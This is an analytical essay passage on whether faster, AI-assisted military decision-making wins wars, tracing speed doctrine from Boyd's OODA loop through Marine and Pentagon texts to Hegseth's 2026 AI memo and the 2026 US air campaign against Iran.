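Lindsay starts with how armed forces are organised and expects AI to make people more important in war. He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Current AI mainly makes predictions, in the broad sense of filling in missing information. Software may estimate that there is a 70% chance a truck is a launcher and that three civilians are nearby, but someone must still judge whether destroying the truck is worth the risk to the civilians.

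As predictions become easier to produce, a headquarters needs more people to make them useful by collecting data, repairing the system and deciding what to do. These people will disagree about goals, access to data and what the results mean. Lindsay therefore expects machines to increase argument within organisations, whereas Schwarz fears they will end it.

Some military customs also make it harder to accept an unexplained answer. Lindsay draws on Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell's list of conditions in which machine learning works well. One condition is that nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision. Headquarters usually don't meet it, because commanders press their subordinates for reasons and expect staff officers to show their evidence. But a language model can now write a persuasive list of reasons for almost any target, so a commander who asks only for an explanation may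 get one without learning whether anyone has checked it.

The main weakness in Lindsay's argument is that an organisation may need judgement and still not exercise it. An officer who treats "70%" as an instruction to fire has made the decision badly, but the strike goes ahead. Armed forces may also use software before the conditions for its success exist. Lindsay expected the most promising uses to be in logistics and administration, and joked that war at machine speed would always be ten years away. US headquarters have since used Maven on thousands of targets in Iran. This shows that poor conditions for automation are not enough to keep it out of targeting, though it does not show that Maven worked well there.

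In his part of *Myth, Power, and Agency*, Lindsay discusses the *Iliad*, in which Achilles refuses to fight because his commander has insulted him, then returns to avenge a friend. Lindsay argues that anger, status and loyalty still shape how soldiers use their weapons, and that AI will probably amplify these feelings. On this view, a vengeful commander might welcome a long target list because it lets him do what he already wants to do. Schwarz's theory implies that he would defer to the software even when it recommended restraint. Studying cases in which the software and the commander disagreed could help to distinguish between the two explanations.

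### Mission command

Many Western armies teach mission command, an approach with roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army. The commander states what he wants to achieve and why, and leaves his subordinates to work out how. They may depart from the plan if circumstances change, as long as they serve its purpose. US Army doctrine calls this disciplined initiative. If a lieutenant ordered to stop missile attacks finds a grain lorry where the target list shows a launcher, he should hold his fire and look elsewhere.

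Official guidance on AI often takes a similar view of human judgement. In *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, a guide for commanders from a NATO-accredited air power centre, Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026) write that AI's true power lies in supporting human decisions, not replacing them. Such statements show that armed forces do not officially teach officers to obey machines, but they are weaker evidence of what officers do at two in the morning with 200 targets waiting. Schwarz quotes Hannah Arendt's remark that people get used to having rules more than to the rules' content. Headquarters staff could likewise recite the principle of human judgement while approving everything on their screens.

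Mission command may also be a weaker safeguard for a staff than for a unit in the field. It encourages subordinates to adapt a plan, but not necessarily to question the intelligence behind it. It depends on trust between colleagues, so an officer may accept a flawed assessment because he trusts the captain who sent it, without knowing that the captain only forwarded the software's answer. It also favours quick action, which can discourage a second look. An officer at headquarters is in principle as free to use his initiative as a lieutenant in the field, but he may have only the software's output to go on, whereas the lieutenant can see the situation for himself.

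## How did speed come to be seen as the way to win?

Mission command rewards officers who act before a chance disappears. Over the past fifty years, American officers and officials have developed that preference into a broader theory that the faster side tends to win. John Boyd, a retired fighter pilot, taught from the 1970s that a side could confuse its enemy by acting faster. In January 2026 Hegseth told the whole Pentagon that "speed wins". The main military texts from the years between present speed as an advantage but not a guarantee of victory, and they differ widely in the conditions they attach.

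### Boyd and the OODA loop

In the 1960s Boyd devised a way to compare fighter aircraft by how quickly they could gain or lose energy, which changed how engineers designed fighters. POGO's *Colonel John Boyd's "Patterns of Conflict" Online* treats the theory of war he developed after retiring in 1975 as his greatest work. He presented it mainly in briefings, which grew as he read more history. Kanban University's *Lean and Profitable SD* (2022) lists a 24-slide briefing on air combat from August 1976 and a 185-slide version of *Patterns of Conflict*, his main briefing on war in general, from December 1986.

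Boyd described fighting as a cycle, known as the OODA loop. A pilot observes his opponent's movement, orients himself by working out what it means, decides on a response and acts, then starts again. If one pilot changes direction every two seconds and his opponent needs three seconds to see a turn, understand it and respond, each response comes after the first pilot has already changed direction again.

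In a chart reproduced in *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010), Boyd advised anyone who wants to win to keep up "a faster tempo or rhythm" than the enemy, and preferably to get inside the enemy's loop. He valued speed because he thought it would leave the enemy unable to form a mental picture that matched events, causing confusion and disorder. A 1987 briefing quoted in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* describes the aim as trapping the adversary in "a world of uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion".

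A simpler version of Boyd's theory became much better known. *Boyd's OODA Loop* (2020) quotes the scholar Frans Osinga's account of it, in which success in war depends on going through the cycle faster than the opponent. Boyd's chart does recommend a faster tempo, but his admirers dropped his explanation of why tempo works. That explanation also implies that tempo will sometimes fail, because quick moves won't confuse an enemy who isn't trying to follow them.

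They also paid less attention to orientation. War on the Rocks describes it as the context through which people filter information, including their experience and cultural traditions, so two pilots can see the same turn and draw different conclusions. In a headquarters, an analyst orients by comparing the software's label with the informant's report and judging which is right. A staff can shorten its loop by leaving that step to the software. If the label is wrong, the staff will act quickly on a false picture, which is the condition Boyd wanted to create in the enemy. An enemy who knew how the software worked could use decoys to cause such an error.

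James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, argues in an essay for CSIS, a Washington think tank, that pressure for "rapid looping" may lead stressed soldiers to hand their thinking to AI tools and trust them too much. He infers this from general research on people under time pressure and does not test it on a military staff. Johnson adds that Boyd wanted senior commanders to leave tactical decisions to subordinates, but that generals with live battlefield data will be tempted to interfere.

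Johnson also reports the objection that the loop has little to offer outside air combat, for example in a civil war or a nuclear crisis. He replies that Boyd never designed it as a complete theory of victory. According to War on the Rocks, Boyd first used it to describe two identical fighters that start from a neutral position. Almost everything is equal except the pilots' thinking and reactions, so being faster at these is unusually likely to decide the result. Armies, however, usually differ in numbers, supplies, terrain and willingness to go on fighting.

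### Speed in Marine Corps doctrine

The U.S. Marine Corps turned many of Boyd's ideas into doctrine. General Charles Krulak, who led the Corps in the late 1990s, credited Boyd with teaching Marines about "compressing time, using time as an ally". *Warfighting*, the Corps' basic manual, states that "speed is a weapon". It distinguishes speed over distance from tempo, the ability to keep operating quickly over time, and calls tempo "often the most important" weapon in manoeuvre warfare.

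In the U.S. Marine Corps manual, manoeuvre means attacking an enemy's weak points so that its forces can no longer work together, even if many of them survive. The manual contrasts this with attrition, the piece-by-piece destruction of enemy forces. Another chapter extends manoeuvre from space to time, so that a force can gain an advantage by operating faster than its enemy as well as by reaching a better position.

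The Marines attach several conditions to speed. They write that a force cannot sustain high speed indefinitely, and describe a rhythm of "fast, slow, fast again". They warn that manoeuvre done badly carries a greater risk of catastrophe than attrition does. They also write that boldness can take the form of "calculating patience", in which a commander waits for the enemy to commit himself before striking.

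The most useful condition on the claim that speed wins is that only relative speed matters. Suppose a US staff needs 60 minutes to make a decision and the enemy needs 90. The staff can double its 30-minute lead by cutting its own time to 30 minutes or by jamming the enemy's radios until the enemy needs 120. The second method leaves the staff its full hour for checking. Advocates of machine speed usually consider only the first, although the Marine manual recommends both.

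The manual also gives a reason to doubt that Boyd and the Marines had a fast targeting system in mind. It associates attrition with treating the enemy as a collection of targets, applying firepower efficiently and measuring progress in numbers. Stanley's praise for Maven, which rests on 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, fits that description well. A headquarters can carry out attrition very quickly without disrupting the enemy's understanding. The number of targets struck does not show whether the strikes on Iran also had that effect.

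Some Marine teaching urges speed with fewer reservations. *Being Faster*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' manual on tactics, says that good tacticians feel guilty when idle and are always telling themselves and others, "Faster! Faster!" Its examples are practical, such as a repair team that returns a damaged vehicle to action overnight instead of in two days. Such urgency does little harm if the mechanics still test the brakes. But the same advice could make an analyst feel idle for stopping to check a doubtful label.

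### Speed of command and the hope of lasting dominance

In January 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka published an article on what they called network-centric warfare in *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's magazine. They wanted to connect sensors, commanders and weapons so that units could share one picture of the battlefield. A ship could then fire at an aircraft that only another ship's radar had detected. One of their main terms was "speed of command". *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age*, an article with the same title as a 1999 lecture by Cebrowski, defines this as converting a superior information position into action.

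Cebrowski and Garstka borrowed the idea of "lock-out" from business, where one company's early success can leave its rivals unable to compete, as when VHS drove out Betamax. A force that acted fast enough might likewise close off an enemy's options before he could use them. The Marines had expected to be fast for a while and then slow again. Lock-out went further, because the enemy could not recover when his opponent slowed down.

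Soon afterwards, T. X. Hammes, a Marine colonel, attacked the comparison between war and business in *War Isn't A Rational Business*. He argued that a company must compete in its market, but an enemy can refuse to fight the kind of war in which his opponent is fastest. The enemy can hide among civilians, negotiate, or prolong the conflict until the other side loses the political will to continue. Hammes called the promise of much faster decisions untrue and, in many situations, irrelevant.

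Hammes, a critic, summarizes Cebrowski and Garstka's position as a belief in "total dominance". The later article more modestly presents network-centric warfare as a means of carrying out a strategy, and says that whatever the question, the concept is "neither the answer nor the plan to obtain the answer". Supporters of networks could therefore hope for lock-out without believing that a network would win a war on its own.

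Official accounts kept the hope but presented it more as a chain of cause and effect. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the Pentagon told Congress in 2001 that networks improve information sharing, which improves awareness of the situation. Better awareness, it said, lets units coordinate themselves and increases speed of command, and together these effects "dramatically increase mission effectiveness". This reasoning leaves out the enemy, who could feed false information into the network. Units would share it just as efficiently, and greater speed of command would leave them less time to notice that it was false.

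By then, the network's supporters were using Boyd's language. Smith notes in *Network-Centric Warfare* that the new networks were often described as a way to increase speed of command and get inside the enemy's OODA loop. He complains that these descriptions still didn't explain how this would help win a war.

### Decision superiority

The Pentagon's senior officers set a more careful goal, decision superiority, in *Joint Vision 2020* (2000), a plan for how US forces should develop over the following two decades. They defined it as "better decisions arrived at and implemented faster than an opponent can react". They added that superior information does not automatically produce superior decisions, which also depend on organisation, training and experience.

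Their definition of decision superiority sets a threshold for speed. Suppose an enemy crew needs 30 minutes to pack up a missile launcher and drive away, and a headquarters can find and strike it in 20. Cutting that to two minutes would not make the strike any more timely, but it would remove 18 minutes in which somebody could have found out that the supposed launcher was a grain lorry. The faster process would help only if the launcher sometimes left sooner, or if the staff used the time saved to deal with other launchers. A headquarters that wants decision superiority, rather than simply the greatest possible speed, therefore needs to know how quickly its enemy can react.

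*Joint Vision 2020* also contains the most confident sentence in these official documents, "We will win", in a passage on "full spectrum dominance", the ability to defeat any adversary in any kind of operation. In the same sentence, the document warns that war will be neither easy nor bloodless. Just before that, it says that nobody can eliminate the fundamental sources of friction, the many small difficulties that make plans go wrong, and it lists the "frailties of machines and information" among them. It also predicts that enemies will adapt and buy much of the same technology. It bases its confidence on the whole planned force, including people and training, and speed is only one part of that force.

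### When does the human become an impediment?

Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, helped to change the question from how machines could help people decide faster to whether people could keep up. In 2015 programs from Google and Microsoft labelled images in a well-known test more accurately than people did. Work told the Center for Public Integrity, for a 2019 investigation published with The Atlantic, that this news helped to convince Pentagon officials that machines could be better than people at detecting objects. He asked "at what point is the human an impediment?" at machine speed, and answered that no human can keep up, "so you've got to delegate to machines".

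The argument is strong for some kinds of defence. A missile travelling at two miles a second covers 200 miles in 100 seconds, so a crew that first detects it at that distance has no time for a staff discussion. Cyber-attacks can be faster still. But most decisions in a headquarters have no such deadline. A bridge on a target list will still be there tomorrow, and an hour of legal review rarely makes a plan for a week's operations useless. Work's question therefore has different answers for an air-defence battery and for the officers who prepare a target list, even though software may speed up the work of both.

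Work thought other things mattered besides speed. He told Joint Force Quarterly in 2017 that the aim was "not just about making faster decisions" but about achieving effects on the battlefield faster. A staff that approves a strike in one minute gains little if the aircraft needs an hour to arrive. In Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021), he predicted that the side with the best algorithms would have "a decisive advantage" and called for training officers to combine the strengths of people and machines. The article added that it was unclear how freely commanders could reject a machine's recommendations in a war fought at machine speed.

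Will Roper, who ran a Pentagon office that developed new weapons before he took charge of buying them for the Air Force, went further, telling the Center for Public Integrity that the first country to integrate AI into its arsenal might have "an advantage forever". He feared that another country would get there first. His claim resembles Cebrowski and Garstka's lock-out, but applied to whole nations.

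John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, called the coming form of conflict "hyperwar". They expect people to give broad instructions while machines plan and carry out missions, making thousands of decisions without further input. In *AI Will Change War* (2021), the summary of a talk they gave at the National Defense University, they write that hyperwar could "collapse the decision action loop". They also call for safer and more explainable AI. Work treats hyperwar as another name for what he calls algorithmic warfare, and expects it to dominate wars between great powers in 20 to 25 years.

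Hyperwar is a forecast about how people will fight, and it does not imply that the faster side will win. If two armies both cut the time they take to make a decision from 60 minutes to one, neither gains a speed advantage over the other, and each has 59 fewer minutes to check the decision. Either army might still refuse to slow down alone because it fears the other would exploit the delay. The forecast could therefore come true even if neither side benefited.

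### From joint command to AI adoption

General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 2015 to 2019, popularised the phrase "speed of relevance", meaning fast enough for a decision to still matter. The Strategy Bridge's *How Relevant Is the Speed of Relevance* quotes his claim that information operations, space and cyber capabilities, and ballistic missiles have made conflict "faster and more complex than at any point in history". His claim may be true of an exchange of missiles, but wars can still last for years.

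The Pentagon's plan for keeping up was Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. The Sixteenth Air Force's *Decision Superiority Through Joint All-Domain Command and Control* argues that fast and stealthy weapons make time more valuable, and that forces must operate at "the speed of relevancy" to deter and defeat them. Its plan includes adding "machine-enabled insights" to the picture that commanders share. This gives software a part in orientation, the step where Boyd expected experience and culture to shape how a person interpreted the facts.

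In 2023 the Pentagon made decision advantage the purpose of its strategy for adopting data, analytics and AI. Among other things, it sought kill chains, or strike processes, that were fast, precise and resilient. The strategy also stressed delivering software quickly and getting many people to use it. From then on, officials increasingly used "speed" to mean both how fast a commander decides and how fast the Pentagon adopts new technology.

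### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's memo of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, is mostly about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In the memo, Hegseth orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and launches seven projects. One of them, Agent Network, will develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

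In the four-sentence passage headed "Speed Wins", Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He tells the department to treat cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables", and to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He also orders the chief AI office to set measures of "deployment velocity and operational cycle-time" for all seven projects and report on them every month.

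Hegseth's argument depends on the comparison with a race, which the fastest competitor wins by definition. An army can adopt a technology first and still lose the war if the technology works poorly or the enemy finds a way around it. The conclusion that "speed wins" therefore needs evidence that faster adoption leads to military success, and Hegseth offers none.

He does not define cycle time either. It could mean the time needed to improve a program, the time needed to carry out a strike, or both. Elsewhere in the memo, he says he wants to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" and to update software "faster than the enemy can adapt". The second aim is close to Boyd's, though it concerns programmers rather than pilots. But Boyd also had a theory of what speed does to the enemy's mind, which the memo lacks.

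"Alignment" is just as ambiguous. AI researchers use the word for whether a system does what its makers and users intend, and officials also use it for agreement between offices. Hegseth could be telling the department to accept some software that doesn't behave as intended so that it can move faster, or telling it not to wait until every office agrees. The surrounding orders fit both readings, since he wants to remove obstacles in testing and certification as well as in contracting and data sharing.

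In either case, Hegseth applies one rule to very different tools. Suppose another month of testing would remove half of a program's errors. If the program drafts routine letters, the month is probably not worth waiting for, because users can correct the letters themselves. If it proposes targets, the month could prevent the deaths of the people in the grain lorries. Speed can still be the better choice in a trial, where users find faults that the programmers missed and nobody dies from them. Hegseth's rule is most convincing in peacetime experiments, but he told officials to approach such trade-offs "as if we were at war", and less than two months later US forces were fighting Iran.

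To enforce the rule, Hegseth creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that Congress has not written into law. Many of the department's safeguards are its own policies, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and the wording appears broad enough to cover them. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* likewise describes a power to waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. It quotes a related memo in which Hegseth says that mission command also governs weapons buying, with leaders who set the intent and "remove blockers".

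Hegseth also wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. This would give staffs more capable software but less time to learn where it goes wrong. Suppose a model errs in 5% of its answers, and a staff wants to measure that rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. The staff must check about 456 answers, which takes 23 days at 20 a day. If a new model arrived every two months, the staff would spend more than a third of its time with each one finding out how far to trust it. A central office could do much of this testing before users received the model, but it would have to finish within the 30 days.

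The memo also uses funding to encourage adoption. Hegseth wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use AI systems and on the systems' "mission impact". He does not ask anyone to measure how often the software is wrong or how often people catch its mistakes. Exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding. An exercise that compares a staff with AI to a staff without it would presumably pass, but commanders now have a reason to drop the staff without AI, and without that comparison they could not tell whether the software helped.

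Emil Michael, the under secretary who has overseen Maven's change of language models, went further than Hegseth. GovCIO Media quotes him as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era" and that the department will match the pace of the American AI industry. The reference to industry suggests that he too was thinking about adopting technology, but his wording makes speed part of what victory means, so a force could count itself victorious for being quick.

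### Britain, NATO and China

British Army doctrine treats tempo much as the US Marines do, as a rate of activity relative to the enemy. It includes the speed of deciding, acting and moving from one activity to the next, so a headquarters that produces plans in seconds but leaves its brigades a day behind does not have a high tempo. The NATO-accredited handbook by Chochtoulas and Nayyar likewise places AI's main value in supporting human decisions. NATO members also want faster decisions, but these texts don't support the idea that speed alone will be enough.

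Chinese military writers use "intelligentised" war to mean conflict in which AI is used throughout weapons, intelligence and command. In 2017 the American analyst Elsa Kania reported that some of them expected a "battlefield singularity", a point at which human thinking can no longer keep pace with combat and armies have to hand many decisions to machines. This idea closely resembles hyperwar, and it too is a forecast about human limits, not about which side would win once both had passed that point.

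Each country's forecasts can strengthen the other's. Work told Axios that China was ahead of the United States in several areas of AI, including access to data, while Chinese strategists study American programmes closely. An American officer may take Chinese writing on the singularity as evidence that China is about to remove people from its decisions, and a Chinese officer may conclude the same about the United States from American writing on hyperwar. Writing that is partly a reaction to the other side is not independent evidence that machine speed is necessary.

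### Does doctrine promise a right to victory?

The podcast description that mentions "a preordained right to victory" attributes this promise to doctrine. A text would support that wording if it taught that a force which reached machine speed would win regardless of what the enemy did. The main texts make weaker claims:

| Source | Kind of text | Claim about speed | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|---|
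| Boyd's chart in *Boyd's Big Ideas* | Briefing | To win, be faster or get inside the enemy's loop | Works by confusing the enemy |
| U.S. Marine Corps | Doctrine | "Speed is a weapon" | Only relative speed matters, and it can't last |
| *Joint Vision 2020* | Official vision | Better and faster decisions help US forces to win | Not automatic, and friction remains |
| Work in Axios | Interview | The best algorithms give "a decisive advantage" | Officers must learn to work with AI |
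| Roper in the Center for Public Integrity | Interview | The first to integrate AI might have "an advantage forever" | Only a possibility |
| Hegseth's memo for the Department of War | Policy order | "Speed wins" in the AI race | None |
| Michael in GovCIO Media | Public statement | "Speed defines victory" | None |

None of these texts says that speed guarantees victory. Boyd's advice to be faster "in order to win" leaves open the possibility of being faster and still losing, just as a runner must train to win a marathon but can train and still lose. The Marine manual, the only text in the table that is doctrine in the strict sense, is also among the most careful. It rejects any "formulaic approach to war", which a guaranteed reward for speed would be. Taken literally, the podcast's wording is therefore wrong about doctrine.

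It is a fairer description of how some officials talk. Hegseth and Michael equate speed with winning and attach no conditions, and Roper's "advantage forever" comes close to meaning a victory that nobody could reverse. The Pentagon seems to have grown steadily less careful since Boyd partly because manuals are being compared with slogans. A manual has room for qualifications that a memo or a press statement usually leaves out. The Marines were also already writing "Faster! Faster!" in the 1990s.

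The slogans may still influence a headquarters more than the doctrine does, because Hegseth attached money and monthly reports to his slogans. If an officer's superiors measure his section's cycle time and nobody measures its errors, he has good reason to act as though speed wins, even if he learned from the Marine manual that a force must sometimes slow down.

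## Does deciding faster win wars?

Deciding faster helps most when an engagement lasts minutes, as in missile defence. In longer operations, planning takes up little of the total time. A force can also hit thousands of targets without achieving its aims. The United States struck Iran at a very high rate in 2026 and did heavy damage, but more than seven months later the two countries still had no lasting settlement.

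The argument for speed is that software shortens analysis and planning, so less time passes between finding a target and hitting it. A force that strikes sooner, and strikes more targets a day, would then destroy weapons before the enemy can use or hide them. The enemy would lose the means to fight back and accept terms it would otherwise have refused. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, skips the intermediate steps. According to Newsmax, he said that cutting a kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

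### How much time faster planning saves

Suppose software cuts planning from 19 minutes to one, roughly the change that the Air Force reported from DASH-3. If a crew must stop an incoming missile, and planning and firing together used to take 20 minutes, they now take two, a reduction of 90%. If aircraft must strike a depot, the whole cycle might take three hours, because the aircraft have to fly there and somebody has to assess the damage. The software shortens that cycle to two hours and 42 minutes, a reduction of 10%, and even instant planning would save less than 11%.

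A faster missile crew may also have time to see a miss and fire again. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting and the two attempts are independent, the second shot raises the chance of stopping the missile to 1 − 0.3², or 91%. But this kind of automation still depends on slow decisions that people made earlier. War on the Rocks notes that automated air defences can complete an engagement without a person, but only in a narrow range of situations and within limits people set in advance.

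The longer the flight, the smaller the share of total time the software saves. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that 18 bomber sorties against Iran were round trips from the United States of more than 30 hours each, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). Saving 18 minutes would shorten such a mission by about 1%. The share is much larger if armed aircraft are already in the air nearby. When a launcher leaves its tunnel ten minutes' flight from one of them, the same software cuts the time to a strike from 29 minutes to 11, which may be soon enough to hit the launcher before it moves.

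Fast planning can also increase the number of strikes without making any of them much quicker. A thousand plans at 19 minutes each take about 317 hours of work, enough to occupy 13 planners for 24 hours straight. At one minute each, they take about 17 hours. The time saved helps only a force that has enough aircraft, bombs and valid targets for a thousand strikes.

### Decisions that speed does not improve

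In his essay for CSIS, James Johnson argues that Boyd's full model of the OODA loop is about more than speed because it emphasises orientation so heavily. He doubts that software can handle orientation in war, since an enemy rarely follows the same rules and often tries to change them, so data from past fights can mislead. Johnson also lists questions that quicker staff work would not answer, such as when a state should sue for peace and which interests are worth soldiers' lives. He accepts that software makes some standardised work, including logistics, faster and more accurate, but he fears that success in small engagements will lead policymakers to neglect the strategic effects.

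War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical case in which intelligence officers locate an enemy commander responsible for many coalition deaths. A strike on him would be lawful, but he is also in talks with a faction that is exploring a ceasefire, through a back channel that took months to set up. Then he prepares to move. Software might cut the planning of the strike from an hour to a minute, but if his death would end the talks and prolong the war, faster planning would only cause that harm sooner.

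Fast networks can also spread failures. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* points out that Boyd developed his ideas for independent pilots, whose loyalty was rarely in doubt. One traitor can do only local harm, but an enemy who corrupts software shared by many units could mislead them all at once. The article recommends keeping some stand-alone equipment and training people to fight without networks, though it accepts that forces must risk heavy automation where speed is critical.

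### When both sides are fast

If both opponents rely on fast systems, a crisis may escalate before their leaders can intervene. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists "flash wars" among the dangers analysts expect from military AI. If each side's systems answered an attack in 30 seconds and the leaders needed ten minutes to gather, the two sides could launch a total of 20 attacks in that time.

The research organisation RAND explored this danger in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong describes a future scenario in which China was the dominant power in the region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were also involved. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their military systems. RAND found that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation, meaning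 that the fighting intensified without anyone intending it to.

Players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. This could be dangerous outside a game, because a government that hands control to machines to look determined has less time to notice that the enemy wants to back down. Wong and her colleagues expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

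RAND calls the study exploratory. One wargame can show how a crisis might get out of hand, but not how likely that is. To measure the effect of speed, researchers would have to play the same crisis many times with fast systems and with slow ones. The finding also applies more directly to weapons that act on their own than to software such as Maven. A staff that sorts its reports in half the time could give its leaders longer to think, but escalation becomes more likely if the leaders respond sooner instead.

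### The pace of the campaign against Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February 2026, and Israel struck more than 750 others, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The later US rates in this table come from running totals in WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026), and the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026).

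| Days of the campaign | US running total at the end | Approximate targets per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | More than 1,250 | 250 |
| 3–13 | About 6,000 | 430 |
| 14–29 | More than 11,000 | 310 |
| 30–38 | More than 13,000 | 220 |

Mark Cancian and Chris Park, who wrote the CSIS analysis, think the pace fell after the first day because commanders were saving long-range missiles that cost about $3.5 million each. It rose again between days 7 and 10, after strikes had weakened Iran's air defences enough for aircraft to fly over much of the country and drop guided bombs costing less than $100,000 each. After that, the aircraft needed maintenance and the crews needed rest. The original target list was probably running out too, and staff needed time to identify, validate and plan each new target. Software can speed up some of that staff work, but it doesn't reduce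 the crews' need for rest.

Israel's campaign against Hezbollah in Lebanon in September 2024 started similarly. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, reports that the Israeli military claimed 1,600 targets in the first 24 hours and 280 on a day later that week. In both wars the attackers had prepared for years, and a force with a large stock of ready targets can strike quickly until it has used them up.

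### How much of the pace was due to AI?

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven could review damage reports after a strike and produce new target lists within minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools turned "hours and sometimes even days" of work "into seconds". A Washington Post source, quoted second-hand by Hvylya, said that Maven and Claude had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations".

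None of these statements is backed by a count of the strikes the software made possible. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next during the campaign. Daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. But the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what this use had produced.

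The first day is the weakest evidence for AI, although officials and journalists cite it most often. The targets came from a list that Central Command had long kept. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* describes years of laborious work by US and Israeli agencies, using human and technical sources. Software may have helped staff assign aircraft and weapons to those targets, but it did not find a thousand of them overnight. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that commentators have focused on the technology and neglected the organisation around it, and that "AI targeting system" is a poor description of Maven.

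Speed probably mattered more for the roughly 4,000 targets, out of 13,000, that appeared during the fighting. Caine said that US forces "immediately addressed" these through rapid command and control, according to LatestLY. These targets are comparable to the launcher leaving its tunnel. But air forces were attacking moving targets long before Maven existed, so the 4,000 figure doesn't measure what AI added.

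The first day's rate is also a poor guide to how long anyone spent on a decision. War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes to get about 86 seconds per strike, but twenty teams working in parallel would have had nearly 29 minutes for each. Staff could also have reviewed much of the old list before the war. An old list saves time safely only if somebody checks that it is still correct, and the strike on the school in Minab apparently relied on outdated information.

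In RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, Burak Oktenli contrasts Epic Fury with Midnight Hammer, the US attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Planners had spent years matching bombs to bunkers for Midnight Hammer, and the bombers released their weapons within about 25 minutes. Oktenli grants that AI gave US forces an advantage in tempo in 2026, but he thinks they lost the point at which someone had to check the data. He overstates the difference between the two operations. Preparation made both attacks fast, since the first day of Epic Fury also drew on targets that staff had chosen long before.

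### What the campaign achieved

According to Caine, the military objectives President Trump set were to destroy Iran's missile and drone capabilities, its navy and its defence industry. Trump's wider goals included ending Iran's nuclear programme and changing its regime, according to KIOS's *What has the U.S. war with Iran accomplished?* (2026). The campaign came much closer to achieving the military objectives than the wider goals.

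By the ceasefire in April, the White House claimed to have destroyed 150 warships and more than 85% of Iran's defence industrial base, including most of its ballistic missiles and launchers. Kyiv Post's *US Intel Says Iran Retains Most Missile Sites* summarises a New York Times report on classified US assessments made within the following month. They found that Iran had kept about 70% of both its mobile launchers and its pre-war missiles. It had also regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasts these findings with Hegseth's claim on 8 April that Iran's military would be "combat-ineffective for years to come".

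According to KQ2, the Pentagon had publicly cited a 90% fall in Iranian missile and drone attacks, not the number of weapons destroyed. Both the 90% and the 70% could be right. If 70% of the launchers survived and missile launches fell to 10% of their initial level, each surviving launcher was firing about a seventh as often as before. Some may have been stuck in tunnels until Iran reopened the entrances. Cancian and Park suggest that Iran was also saving its missiles and that strikes on its leaders had disrupted its command. The campaign may therefore have kept many launchers from firing for weeks without destroying them, which protected people within range but didn't remove the threat.

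The strikes destroyed much of Iran's conventional navy, but the Revolutionary Guards kept some of their smaller vessels and used them to hamper oil shipping in the strait, according to CBS News. Iran had not been blocking the strait before the war. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded in October that the campaign had achieved much of what it set out to do militarily. But if its purpose was to stop Iran projecting power abroad, he thinks it "might well have had the opposite effect" (Froman 2026, *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War*).

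The campaign didn't bring down the regime either, though it killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His son succeeded him nine days into the war. The Cipher Brief's *U.S. Intel’s Sobering Assessment of Iran’s War Resilience* reports that the US National Intelligence Council had judged in February that neither a limited nor a prolonged campaign was likely to produce a new government, even if the leader died. If that judgement was right, faster bombing would not have brought down the regime.

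Iran had also prepared for an attack on its headquarters. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) traces its decentralised command to plans from 2005 to keep the armed forces fighting if they lost their leaders. Iran's strategy was to survive and to raise the cost of the war by striking the Gulf states and closing the strait. The paper says Iran practised something like mission command "while Washington pursued a list of targets". US forces hit more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, but local commanders who already know what to do can act without a fast headquarters.

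Other assessments are more favorable to the United States. Infobae's *Operación Epic Fury* (2026) reports the analyst Matthew Kroenig's view that the United States did not land a final blow but left Iran more fragile than at any time since 1979. Iran International's *UAE says targeting Iran’s energy facilities threatens global energy security* reports that the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment found the campaign had "almost certainly" reduced Iran's ability to project power.

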